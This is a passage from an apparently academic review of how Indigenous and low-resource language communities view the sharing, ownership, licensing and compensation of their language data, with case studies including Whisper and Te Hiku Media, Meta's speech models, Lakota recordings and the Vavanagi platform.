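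Most respondents could not think of a topic that would be harmful to translate. Among those who could, the most common answer was religion, including ceremonies and a healer's sacred songs. A less obvious worry was privacy. Some communities hold their assemblies in their own language partly so that outsiders can't follow, and a good translation program would end that protection even if its developers had trained it only on newspapers. A community could therefore have reason to refuse a tool without objecting to the release of any particular text.

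The first author belongs to an Indigenous community in Mexico, which may have made some people more willing to answer. The paper includes a full Spanish translation so that participants and their communities can read the results.

### Meta's interviews about its own project

In 2022 Meta published translation models for about 200 languages, with code and test data, under the name No Language Left Behind. Its researchers had interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages. Of these languages, 12 are spoken mainly in Africa, eight in South America, seven in Asia, five in North America and four in Europe. The video interviews lasted an hour and a half on average.

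Many of the participants thought that giving developers access to their language might be a necessary trade-off for better technology. If speakers blocked access, they would also block any later benefits. Meta did not publish how many participants held this view, so we can't say whether they were a majority.

The poor quality of existing services helps explain why participants were willing to share data, since refusing would mostly mean keeping those services as they are. A speaker of Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, said that correcting a machine translation took longer than translating by hand. A Tigrinya speaker said that few people in Ethiopia have internet access, and that poor translation further limits how much of the web those people can use. More than half of the participants feared that their languages would become endangered without a sustained effort to use them.

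Most of the participants, though, were immigrants living in the United States or Europe, and 17 of the 44 worked in technology. Meta's researchers acknowledged that both facts could skew the answers. They argued that migrants keep close ties with home, and that people in countries with less technology tend to be more optimistic about it, so the migrants might be more critical than their relatives. That is plausible, but while migrants may be good judges of what a translation service is worth, they can't consent on behalf of communities in their home countries.

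Meta was also asking about something it intended to build. People who agree to a long conversation with a company about its project are probably more sympathetic to the project than those who decline, and they may be reluctant to tell the interviewers that it is a bad idea. Meta then cited the participants' wish for transparency, along with avoiding duplicated work, as a reason for open release. But a speaker can want to know how a system works and where its text came from without wanting everyone to have the text.

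Meta's researchers wrote that access and ownership are separate, and that the data ultimately belong to the speakers. It is hard to see what the speakers could do with this ownership once the files are public.

### Public posts in Indonesia

The largest of the surveys, and one of the most recent, is *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025). It collected 861 responses over two months in late 2024 from speakers of 70 regional languages in 35 of Indonesia's 38 provinces. The researchers sent an online form through their professional contacts to teachers, universities, journalists and language groups, and offered ten cash prizes by lottery.

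Respondents were told that regional-language technology needs a lot of text and audio, and that researchers might collect public posts from their social media. They were then asked whether this would bother them, and 766 (89%) said it would not. Of the other 95, 30 objected only to the use of their text, 29 only to the use of their audio, and 36 to both. The numbers for text and audio are almost identical, so there is no sign here of a special concern about voices. But the wording of the question didn't cover the possibility that someone could use the audio to imitate a speaker.

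The 89% is a poor guide to what people think about open release. The respondents had already published the posts themselves, and the only answer option for people who weren't bothered included the reason "because the data is publicly available". A grandfather who recorded a story for one researcher has not chosen to publish it. Only 25% of respondents believed that existing AI adequately protects personal data, while 44% believed it does not and the rest did not know. Many people apparently don't mind researchers using their posts even though they distrust the technology.

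Al Kautsar and colleagues found that opposition did not depend significantly on how endangered a respondent's language was. This is weak evidence, because after they removed careless answers, only 17 of the 811 respondents spoke a language in the most endangered group. At the whole sample's objection rate of 11%, about two of those 17 would have objected. Twelve of the 17 spoke Hakka, which is declining in Indonesia but has tens of millions of speakers elsewhere.

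The 17 were less enthusiastic than other respondents about every tool except search engines. To find out why, Al Kautsar and colleagues interviewed a government official who works on language revitalisation. The official described Beilel, a language that only five pairs of siblings still understand, and only barely. The siblings had declined the government's offers to revive it because they no longer saw a practical use for it and mostly spoke more accessible languages such as Kabola. Some communities that turn down a language project may therefore simply not want it, rather than have any particular fear about their data.

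### What endangered-language teachers want

Teachers in endangered-language communities tend to judge a technology by whether it helps people learn to speak the language. *Not always about you* reports an informal survey of 23 language teachers from four such communities in North America. Five were Master Speakers, fluent speakers who are recognised by their communities and teach apprentices orally.

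Of the 23 teachers, 22 thought that learning apps could be useful, 20 said the same of programs that split words into their parts, and 19 of speech recognition. One critic of speech recognition called it a way for linguists to fund their own projects and complained that it "doesn't create new speakers". The published questions were about which tools would help, so we can't tell from the answers whether the teachers would put recordings online.

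According to the paper, Master Speakers want, at a minimum, to share the copyright in all of the data and pass that right on to their descendants. They also want physical copies for themselves and for tribal archives. Before anything becomes public, they may ask researchers to remove gossip or culturally sensitive passages. These are mainly demands to have the data returned and to have control over it, and they allow publication only after the speaker has had a chance to edit the material.

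The Karuk of northern California have about 25 speakers, five of them Master Speakers. One Karuk elder thought reading books was fine, but all the speakers should meet at least once a month so that anyone who lacked a word could ask the others. A researcher could help by paying for transport and lunch, which would produce no code, data or models to release.

Cayuga has about 50 people who grew up speaking it, all of them elders, and a growing number of learners. Before building a program to split Cayuga words into their parts, two linguists asked community members whether it would be useful. Teachers had sometimes marked the parts of verbs in different colours and found that this helped students. The linguists started with words from a published grammar, so they did not have to ask the elders for new recordings. With 262 words prepared, the program scored about 50% on a standard measure of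 accuracy, and the linguists planned to report back once it reached about 75%. Waiting until then fits the concern of those respondents in the Americas who worried that learners would pick up mistakes from an unfinished system.

What people want varies a great deal elsewhere too. Al Kautsar and colleagues found that Indonesians ranked search engines as their highest priority and machine translation second. They also summarise earlier surveys, in which 327 speakers of German dialects preferred digital assistants that understand dialect over translation or spell-checking, and speakers of creole languages lacked speech transcription.

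### Credit and pay

People who build the data also complain that others take their work without paying or crediting them. Between June and October 2024, *Building Better* surveyed 81 NLP researchers and annotators, whom it reached through social media, mailing lists, online groups and direct e-mails. They worked on more than 70 languages with little or moderate amounts of data. About 60% wanted to build technology for their own languages, so many answered as speakers as well as researchers.

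More than 67% said that at least once they had not received proper credit, such as payment for labelling data or authorship of a paper they had contributed to substantially. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Others had joined an online community after someone told them it was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Well-known researchers had also taken first authorship of papers they had contributed little or nothing to.

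Radiya-Dixit (2024), in *Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age*, reports that only 33% of surveyed researchers consistently received credit. This looks like the *Building Better* result stated the other way round, since the survey descriptions match and *Building Better* thanks Radiya-Dixit for feedback, so it shouldn't count as a second study. The 33% may be too low for annotators in general, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer a survey about credit. *Building Better* acknowledges the risk of selection bias.

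The same respondents complained that existing resources for their languages were often not freely available. People can want open data and still object to working on it unpaid. A student who was paid and named as an author will probably be pleased when a dataset goes online, but one who labelled sentences for two months and got only a T-shirt may resent that even more people now benefit from the unpaid work. *Building Better* recommends legally binding contracts for annotators and a discussion of authorship before the project starts. According to Radiya-Dixit, the African research group Masakhane already credits people as authors for contributing data or lived experience, as well as for analysis and writing.

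Many of these problems also arise with data other than language. For *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (2021), Abebe and colleagues interviewed African data experts about data sharing in general, then combined the answers with their own experience to create fictional characters. The main problems they identified were unequal power, too little investment in trust, and disregard for local knowledge. In a summary on ICTworks, they say that anyone who asks whether data sharing is beneficial also needs to ask "for whom?". The characters show well how one problem leads to another, but readers can't tell from them how many experts held a view, or which views came from the interviews and which from Abebe and colleagues.

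*Low-Resource, High-Impact* (2025), a tutorial on building language data, announced plans to interview 10 to 15 experts about how they create benchmarks, including how they involve communities. The interviews should produce useful practical advice, but the descriptions of community involvement will come from researchers.

### How the answers compare

| Who answered | Number | Who asked | Views on sharing |
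|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous activists, teachers and leaders in the Americas | 22 | Academic researchers, one from an Indigenous community | Mostly open to sharing; divided over ownership and over releasing an unfinished translator |
| Speakers of 36 low-resource languages, mostly migrants | 44 | Meta | Many accept sharing as the price of better technology |
| Speakers of regional languages in Indonesia | 861 | Academic researchers | 89% don't mind researchers using their public posts |
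| Teachers from four endangered-language communities | 23 | Academic researchers, one of them Karuk | Master Speakers want shared copyright, copies and a chance to edit |
| NLP researchers and annotators | 81 | Academic and government researchers | Want resources to be available, and credit for making them |

Respondents set more conditions on the use of more personal material. People were most relaxed about posts they had already published, while Master Speakers, whose recordings may contain family gossip, asked for the most control. This is consistent with the idea that the kind of data matters more than the number of speakers a language has. But the respondents also differed in country, education and history, so the comparison can't show whether that idea is right.

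*Not always about you* uses a thought experiment about three communities to suggest that size and history matter. A company offers each community help with language technology if its data become public or the company's property. The community with about ten million speakers accepts, and the one with half a million says it will think about it. The third, which has only a handful of fluent speakers, refuses. It remembers a government that tried to wipe out its language and a professor who stopped returning its recordings.

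This explanation is plausible, but none of the surveys tests it. A bad history with researchers could also make people want more openness. The respondent in the Americas who distrusted academics complained, much like the third community, that outsiders were holding on to recordings, and objected that the recordings were not publicly accessible. Being shut out of an archive can lead people either to demand public access or to stop recording altogether.

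The results don't depend much on whether a company or a university asked the questions. Mager and colleagues, who lacked Meta's interest in the outcome, also found support for sharing, which makes Meta's result more believable. People at technology companies don't always argue for openness. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, seven of whom worked at Google, defend a community's right to refuse data collection. They cite research by Kotut and McCrickard on Indigenous communities that asked outsiders not to digitise their language and culture. However, theirs is a position paper and does not commit Google to anything.

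People who want nothing to do with researchers are unlikely to fill in a researcher's online form. The surveys would probably not have reached many of the residents of Kabulwarnamyo, where Bird keeps recordings private, or the elders whose voices the First Peoples' Cultural Council wants to protect. The low number of refusals is therefore weak evidence that refusal is rare.

Even a survey with a perfect sample would not amount to a community's consent. Mager and colleagues stress that their respondents spoke for themselves and not for their peoples. If 89% of a village didn't mind a release, its council could still have a good reason to say no, such as that the release includes a song belonging to one family. A survey can still be a useful check on leaders. If a council says nobody wants the recordings published but most families say they do, a researcher should at least ask the council about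 the disagreement before deciding what to do.

Future surveys would be more useful if they described particular releases. For example, researchers could ask the same people about a newspaper archive and an elder's life story, and offer three choices for each: a copy for the community only, access for approved researchers, or an open licence that also lets companies use the material and build synthetic voices from it. The answers would distinguish people who want everyone to have the data from those who want only their own community to have it.

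## Cases of language data taken, released, kept or returned

The surveys mostly asked people what they would accept. In several recent cases, companies or researchers used a community's recordings or texts, and its members could only react afterwards. In others, community members collected the material and built the tools themselves.

### Whisper and Te Hiku Media

OpenAI released Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, on 21 September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that they trained it on 680,000 hours of audio that people had put on the internet with transcripts. This included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and another 125,000 hours of non-English speech paired with English text. They do not list the websites or mention asking anyone for permission, although they thank "the millions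 of people who were involved in creating the data". OpenAI published the trained models and the code for running them, so anyone can use or adapt Whisper.

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that had accused Lionbridge of digital colonisation, was already building its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori. Members of its team objected to Whisper in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) singled out, they ask where developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and then open-source it.

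Permission to train a model on an interview is separate from permission to release the model, since a speaker who let one company train it might still not want every other company to have it.

The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* reprints more of the post. The team was excited at first because it could adapt Whisper to handle both Māori and English. Then it saw that OpenAI had reported 1,381 hours of te reo Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian, and inferred that OpenAI had scraped them from the web. The team argued that models like Whisper create more opportunities for outsiders than for the communities, and that authoritarian governments could adapt them to spy on Indigenous groups. It also argued that only Māori should sell Māori language services, because non-Māori once tried to make the language extinct.

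The worry about surveillance is reasonable even though Whisper makes many mistakes in Māori, because a government with its own recordings of a language could improve the model by training it further. OpenAI released the model openly, so it cannot stop this. The claim about who may sell services is harder to defend in full because, as Taiuru complained, a Māori company can also charge other Māori for their own language.

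Chandran (2023) asked OpenAI for comment for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* but got no reply, so OpenAI's account comes mainly from the Whisper paper. Taiuru, who had pointed out Te Hiku's conflict of interest in the Lionbridge dispute, sided with Te Hiku this time and warned that Indigenous peoples without control of their data would be "re-colonised". Te Hiku had an interest in the matter, since Whisper competes with its own recogniser. But its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Chandran that it had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, so it was not simply waiting for someone to buy it.

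Te Hiku also tested Whisper. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English recordings that it manages under its own Kaitiakitanga licence. The adapted model made considerably fewer word errors and added punctuation. Te Hiku still said it would not use such a model in its services, for ethical reasons. Further training does not remove what the model learned from the recordings OpenAI used, so permission for the new recordings does not cover the whole model.

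### Checking the 1,381 hours

People who discuss the case usually repeat that OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The number is OpenAI's own, but it probably counts audio that software had labelled as Māori, and nobody seems to have checked how much of it was. Radford and colleagues sorted their recordings like this:

1. One program listened to the recording and guessed the language.
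2. Another program identified the language of the transcript.
3. If the two languages matched, Whisper learned from the pair how to transcribe that language.
4. If they did not match but the transcript was in English, Whisper learned from the pair how to translate that language into English.

The hours of Māori audio in Whisper's training data seem to have been translation examples. Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues (2024), in *Mai Ho`omāuna i ka `Ai*, describe both the Māori and the Hawaiian hours as unlabelled audio. They explain that the training data included no Hawaiian text, only some Hawaiian speech paired with English text.

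If the program that identifies the spoken language mislabels an English video with English captions as Māori, the speech and captions appear not to match. Because the captions are in English, OpenAI's collection then gains a "Māori" translation example that contains no Māori.

Radford and colleagues' collection appeared to have 9,000 hours of Welsh audio with English translations, more than it had for French, Spanish or Russian. They found that most of this audio was in English. They do not report checking the 1,381 hours counted as Māori, but if most of those were also in English, fewer than 700 hours would be in Māori.

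The test results suggest that at least some of it was Māori. The best version of Whisper in the paper had a word error rate of 38.5% for Māori, or roughly 38.5 errors for every 100 words in the correct transcript. For translation from Māori into English, it scored 10.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The smallest version scored 0.3. A model trained without any Māori audio would be unlikely to do as well as the best version, though Hawaiian audio may have helped, since the languages are closely related.

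We can't infer the number of hours from these scores. Across languages, the amount of training audio explained about 83% of the variation in Whisper's transcription results but only 24% of the variation in translation, and Radford and colleagues partly blame mislabelled audio for the difference. Te Hiku's objection doesn't depend on the exact number, because 300 hours taken without permission would raise the same questions as 1,381. But OpenAI's data can't support quoting 1,381 hours as an amount of Māori speech.

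Chaparala and colleagues, by contrast, built on Whisper for Hawaiian. In a small test of 57 clips, Whisper got about 22% of words wrong. They reduced this to about 20% by training a separate model on 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text, which they had permission to use, and using it to help choose between Whisper's possible words. Their title comes from a Hawaiian saying about not wasting food, which they extend to using all the data one has. They do not discuss whether OpenAI had permission for its Hawaiian audio. A community can use an existing model without approving of how a company trained it, though Te Hiku was unwilling to do so.

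### Meta's synthetic voices

In May 2023 Meta released speech models for many more languages than Whisper covers. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, 2023) built speech recognition and synthetic voices for 1,107 languages, mainly from "readings of publicly available religious texts". Such readings are valuable because nobody has to transcribe them; the text already exists. On 54 languages that both systems covered, Meta's recogniser made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper.

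The June 2026 statement by the First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine says that Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a publisher of audio scripture, in apparent violation of the publisher's terms. It says Meta then released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. According to the statement, the 2024 version of Meta's paper reports that the team consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing the voices.

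Both accounts can be true. Anyone can listen to a recording on a website whose terms forbid copying it, so Meta can call the texts publicly available while the publisher's terms rule out what Meta did with the readings.

The complaint about terms is also separate from the complaint about consent. If Faith Comes By Hearing had sold Meta a licence, Meta would have broken no terms, but the people who read for the recordings would still not have agreed to a synthetic voice. Someone who reads scripture aloud for a religious publisher probably wants as many people as possible to hear it, but might not accept a program that can say anything in a similar voice.

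Synthetic voices can imitate a real person, so Meta could have released the speech recogniser first and held back each voice until it had asked the person who read the recordings or the community. Meta could reply that consulting more than a thousand communities would have taken years, during which their speakers would have had no speech recognition. That is a fair reason to release the recogniser without waiting, but a weaker reason to release the voices.

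*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no such system had covered before. Meta trained it on public resources and, in a change from its earlier release, on recordings "gathered through compensated local partnerships".

| Release | Where the speech came from | Pay or consultation | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Whisper, 2022 | Audio with transcripts on the internet | None reported | Models and the code to run them |
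| Meta's 1,107-language models, 2023 | Mainly readings of religious texts | No consultation with Indigenous communities, according to the June 2026 statement | Models, including synthetic voices |
| Meta's Omnilingual ASR, 2025 | Public resources and new recordings | Paid local partners | Open-source models and code |

Paying people is a clear improvement and addresses the complaint that speakers get nothing. But payment doesn't show what they agreed to, or whether the local partners could speak for their communities. The public resources in the data could also include recordings of speakers who were never asked for consent.

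Two features of Omnilingual ASR should reduce the harm. It recognises speech but does not produce it, so nobody can use it directly to imitate a speaker. A community can also add its own language with a handful of recordings, and because the model is open, it should not have to send them to Meta.

### The Algonquian dictionaries

OpenAI and Meta gathered speech from many places. *Data-mining and Extraction* (Junker, 2024) describes data-mining that affected a single resource, the Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project. The project is a shared online infrastructure for a family of North American languages that includes Cree and Innu. Junker raises questions about ethics, vulnerability, responsibility and who benefits, and compares the demand for Indigenous language data to a gold rush.

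A dictionary's editors put it online so that learners can look up words. A learner might need ten entries in an evening, whereas a scraping program can use the same web page to copy every entry in a few hours. The editors want strangers to use the dictionary but not to take all of it, so the usual choice between public and private does not fit very well.

Limiting how many entries a visitor can open in an hour would slow down a scraper, and few learners would notice. But a determined company can spread its requests over many computers, and the limit would hinder a teacher printing a word list for a class. A login would work better, though it would probably put off some elders and casual learners. Dictionary editors at least know what they hold and may notice when somebody copies it, whereas critics of Whisper at Te Hiku could only guess which recordings OpenAI had used.

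### Recordings of Lakota elders

In the Lakota case, the complaint was that an organisation restricted copying. NBC News reported in 2022 that the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit, had spent years recording elders for a dictionary and textbooks. One of the elders was the grandmother of Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher on the Standing Rock reservation in North and South Dakota. When Taken Alive asked for copies, he learned that the consortium held copyright in the materials. The consortium was also selling textbooks to the community. That year, the Standing Rock tribal council voted to banish it.

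Whoever makes a recording, dictionary or textbook usually holds its copyright unless a contract says otherwise. An elder recorded by someone else can therefore end up with no legal say over the recording, even though it contains only the elder's own speech.

A publisher can reasonably answer that textbooks cost money to edit and print, and that copyright stops other people from selling bad copies. This justifies charging for a textbook, but it is a poor reason to restrict what a family does with a recording of its own grandmother, because the recording is almost entirely her work, while the textbook combines the elders' work with the publisher's.

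The council's vote could not settle who controls the recordings, because banning an organisation from tribal land does not transfer the tapes or the copyright. Lakota people also live on other reservations, whose councils might decide differently. A contract signed before the first recording would have been far more useful, especially one giving elders the shared copyright and physical copies that Master Speakers elsewhere in North America ask for.

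Taken Alive called for the freedom to copy, while Te Hiku sought to prevent copying. Both called for their own community to make the decision, so a general rule for or against openness would satisfy neither.

### How Te Hiku built its own recogniser

According to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, Te Hiku dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, of the far north. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, all at Te Hiku, explains how it came to build speech technology. From the 1990s it broadcast a Māori language hour with native-speaking elders, partly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. It kept and digitised the recordings, and needed a speech recogniser to transcribe the large archive and make it searchable.

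NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* says that Te Hiku's staff first explained the project to elders, won their support and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This produced too little speech, so Te Hiku asked the public to join in. The contributors knew who was asking and what the recordings were for. Within ten days, more than 2,500 people had signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours of speech.

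Te Hiku trained its first recogniser on nearly 400 hours of this kind of labelled speech. That is much less than OpenAI's reported 1,381 hours, but every recording came with the Māori words the speaker was reading. Te Hiku then trained a second system, for both Māori and New Zealand English, again using its own data and also drawing on the archive. One person transcribed each recording, a senior language expert reviewed it, and the two discussed any unclear passages. The second system has 120 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the largest Whisper model, so it should be much cheaper to run.

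Duncan and colleagues also built their own test, because they found the usual one, FLEURS, unsuitable. OpenAI used FLEURS for Whisper's Māori scores. It consists of Wikipedia sentences that translators put into many languages and speakers read aloud. The Māori part has misplaced macrons (the marks for long vowels) and grammatical mistakes typical of learners. It appears to have only four speakers, two of whom have poor pronunciation, and some misread the sentences.

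When a speaker misreads a sentence, an accurate transcript can be scored as wrong. In one example from Duncan and colleagues, the speaker gets five of the first fifteen words wrong. A recogniser that transcribed the speaker's actual words would have a 33% error rate on those fifteen, while one that guessed the intended sentence would score perfectly. Whisper's 38.5% error rate may be too high or too low, depending on how often speakers misread and how Whisper handles it.

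Companies still advertise their results on FLEURS. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* claims a word error rate of 3.1% for Māori, far below the 2022 Whisper figure. This suggests that outside companies can now offer good Māori transcription, regardless of Te Hiku's views on who should sell it, but the score mainly measures how well the system handles formal, translated sentences.

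Te Hiku's test covers the speech that its community cares about. The most important part has four native speakers born before 1930, who learned the language at home with little influence from English. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English and people who switch between the two languages. The team found that real switching happened only in speech. The best source was recordings of community meetings, where most of the voices were male, so even a test that a community designs for itself can be unbalanced.

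Scoop reported in September 2024 that Te Hiku's tools work with 92% accuracy and are the best in the world. That figure can't be compared with ElevenLabs' 3.1% unless somebody tests both systems on the same recordings. General-purpose systems still have trouble with older speech and mixed languages. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews in English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori, and found that some versions did poorly at both detecting and transcribing the non-English parts.

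Other archives have since worked with Te Hiku. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a trial of Te Hiku's transcription tool at the Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound. RNZ shared recordings with Te Hiku on the condition that nobody rebroadcasts or reuses them except as agreed. The agreement also provides for a review of whether the tools have got better at dialects and at names that people no longer use. Both sides benefit without RNZ having to publish the recordings.

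Most communities could not easily copy this. Te Hiku had a radio station, decades of recordings and staff who could train models. A government science fund is also paying for Papa Reo, its language technology project, for seven years from 2020. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that Papa Reo designed its methods to support other languages too, such as Hawaiian and Samoan. That would extend the benefit to other communities, if the funding continues after 2027.

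### Vavanagi, a platform run by Hula speakers

*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a much smaller project, run with almost no money. About 10,000 people speak Hula, in Papua New Guinea's Central Province. Hula speakers use the project's website to translate English sentences and record their voices. Olewale belongs to the Hula community, and Merx and Vylomova work at the University of Melbourne.

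The idea for the site came from a WhatsApp group where Hula speakers discuss their language. They had been talking about the long effort to translate the Bible into Hula and whether AI could speed it up. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, built the site with AI coding tools. The technology cost less than $20 in total, including the web address.

An administrator uploads English sentences, group members translate them, and four reviewers check the translations. The reviewers administer the WhatsApp group, so the project relies on people the group already trusted. If reviewers find a problem, they send the translation back with a comment and somebody improves it. So far, 77 translators have produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs. The first 2,000 took two weeks, and the next 1,500 three days.

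Hula speakers in the cities pay for much of the translation done in the village. They each give between 10 and 100 kina to a shared fund, which pays translators 0.10 kina per sentence. If the fund has paid once for each sentence, rewards for the whole collection have cost about 1,200 kina. Each translator receives little, but the money comes from other speakers who want the language to survive, and the translators know what the work is for.

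Olewale and colleagues rank projects on a five-level scale by who started them, who designed them, who runs them and who controls the data. The scale runs from projects where outsiders merely consult the community to projects where the community does everything. It is useful because researchers often call a project "community-based" without saying who made the decisions. The team places its own project, Vavanagi, at the fifth level, but that ranking would be more convincing if someone outside the project had made it.

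Vavanagi stores its data on Firebase, a commercial cloud service owned by Google. The community decides who can see the data but does not have physical custody of it, which OCAP calls possession, and Google could change its prices or terms. A WhatsApp group also leaves out people without smartphones, who probably include some of the oldest and most fluent speakers. The team has added voice recording for elders who are less comfortable writing Hula, and plans to let people contribute by voice alone.

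Reviewers approved 91% of the sentences at the first attempt. This could mean that the translators are very good, or that the reviewers, four volunteers with 12,000 sentences to check, were not very strict. Sentences translated from English may also copy English patterns, as many South Sámi texts copy Norwegian or Swedish ones. Recordings of ordinary conversation would be a useful addition.

Vavanagi has no translation program or speech recogniser yet, though the team plans to train both. The community owns its corpus and has a working website. Getting a useful tool as well will depend partly on people who know how to train models, so the community may need outside help again. If it does, it can set the terms before it shares anything.

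### Getting Hausa and Fongbe text out of commercial models

A community whose texts were used to train a company's model might try to get language data back out of it. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested this in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* with Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers in West Africa, and Fongbe, which has about 2 million in Benin. They argue that AI companies have trained their models on data from these communities, often without explicit consent, and then sell access to the models.

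They wrote 150 prompts in English for each language, asking for things like folktales, recipes, market conversations and vocabulary lists. They sent each prompt once to OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and once to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program then checked whether the answers were long enough and in the right language.

| | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| Usable words per prompt, GPT-4o Mini | 154.6 | 57.2 |
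| Usable words per prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini answers identified as the right language | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash answers identified as the right language | 89% | 63% |

GPT-4o Mini produced about 23,000 usable words of Hausa and 8,600 of Fongbe for less than ten cents. Prompts for Fongbe worked better when they explicitly forbade French and told the model to describe anything it had no word for. With such instructions, 88% of its answers were identifiably Fongbe.

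Adjovi and colleagues think the gap between the two models most likely comes from their training data, but neither company publishes how much Hausa or Fongbe it used. A simpler explanation may be that the experiment limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Gemini 2.5 Flash can use part of that limit for reasoning the user doesn't see, which could explain why its answers averaged only 18 words in Fongbe. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

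No native speaker evaluated the text, as Adjovi and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap because tone marks distinguish Fongbe words, such as *kó* ("harvest") and *kò* ("build"). Nearly all of GPT-4o Mini's Fongbe answers had tone marks, but the program only counted them and could not check whether they were right.

It is also doubtful whether this returns anything to the community. Adjovi and colleagues compared the Hausa output with a well-known Hausa dataset and found little overlap, so they conclude that the model was writing new text rather than repeating what it had memorised. That avoids copyright trouble, but it means that the community gets back a machine's imitation of its language, such as a folktale about a tortoise and a lion that GPT-4o Mini made up rather than one passed down by its speakers.

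Adjovi and colleagues are releasing the text under an open licence that allows any use with credit, and recommend that native speakers check it before anyone relies on it. A Fongbe school, OpenAI or Google could all use it. If people post it online without the warning, later models may learn from its mistakes, as could happen with the bad machine translations that filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia. The risk is small for Hausa, which has plenty of other text. But the method could produce a few million words of unchecked Fongbe for very little money, and those could do much more damage. It would be safer to give the output to Fongbe speakers first and publish only what they had corrected.

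### How common such cases are

The Welsh recordings show that a company can badly miscount how much speech it has in a language, and Te Hiku's recogniser shows that a community organisation can build a speech recogniser without taking recordings from the web. Both cases are well documented, but one example of each is not enough to estimate how often companies miscount or how many communities could do what Te Hiku did.

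Publicly known cases are not typical. Te Hiku's staff include journalists and data scientists and write in English, so they could read OpenAI's paper closely and get their objections into the international press. Speakers of most of the 1,107 languages in Meta's 2023 release may never have heard of it. The June 2026 statement names four Indigenous languages of Canada, but we cannot tell from the other communities' silence whether they were pleased, angry or unaware.

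Success stories have a similar problem, because the people who built Vavanagi and Te Hiku's tools also wrote the papers about them, and a community whose volunteers lost interest after 300 sentences is unlikely to publish a paper. Several of the complaints also come from the same small group of people. For example, Junker and Mahelona both contributed to the June 2026 statement, so it is not entirely separate evidence.

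A better estimate would need a sample that does not depend on who complains. Someone could pick 50 languages at random from those that Omnilingual ASR covers, trace the recordings for each one to the people who made them, and ask the speakers what they had agreed to, whether they were paid, and whether they had ever seen the result. Meta could make this much easier by publishing where the recordings for each language came from. Only OpenAI could do this for Whisper, because nobody else knows which recordings it used.

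## Licences and access rules between open and closed

People who hold language data can share it on conditions instead of choosing between an open release and a closed server. They usually set the conditions in a licence, which gives the rights owner's standing permission to anyone who follows its terms. Māori and African groups have written their own licences because they think the standard open ones mostly help large foreign companies.

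A licence governs what users may do with data. It can be legally valid even if the speakers never agreed to it, as long as whoever issued it owns the rights.

### Public domain and Creative Commons

Under a CC0 dedication, the owner gives up copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may then use the work for any purpose without asking permission or giving credit. Common Voice, Mozilla's project for collecting speech from volunteers, applies CC0 to its recordings and requires it for the sentences people read aloud.

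Common Voice has 191.1 hours of speech in Quechua languages, as Huaman, Huaman and colleagues report in *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025). Its 12 hours of Puno Quechua, from southern Peru, came from only 14 people, an average of 51 minutes each. As with the Haida recordings, that may be enough for strangers to imitate some of the speakers' voices, and CC0 does not forbid this. Huaman and colleagues want language communities to understand CC0 fully, and suggest exploring community-centred licences or benefit-sharing agreements.

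CC BY 4.0, a slightly stricter licence from the non-profit Creative Commons, lets anyone copy, change or sell the material if they credit its makers and say what they changed. The owner cannot revoke the licence. A user who breaks the terms loses permission automatically, but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

The largest South African speech collection uses CC BY 4.0. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which has about 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages from people who signed consent contracts and were paid. The makers added an ethical use statement that rules out voice cloning, but under CC BY 4.0 a licensor's special requests do not bind users. Users who want to respect the makers' wishes can follow the statement, but it probably gives nobody grounds to sue. A speaker whose voice was cloned might have a stronger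 claim under privacy law, because the licence does not cover speakers' own privacy rights.

Marivate and colleagues say they chose CC BY for *Swivuriso* because they wanted openness, and they concede that the choice shows the shortcomings of standard licences for African data. Chijioke Okorie, who worked on *Swivuriso*, also co-designed an African alternative to such licences. The Gates Foundation and Meta funded the project, and terms that charged foreign companies might have been awkward for these funders, though that is only a guess.

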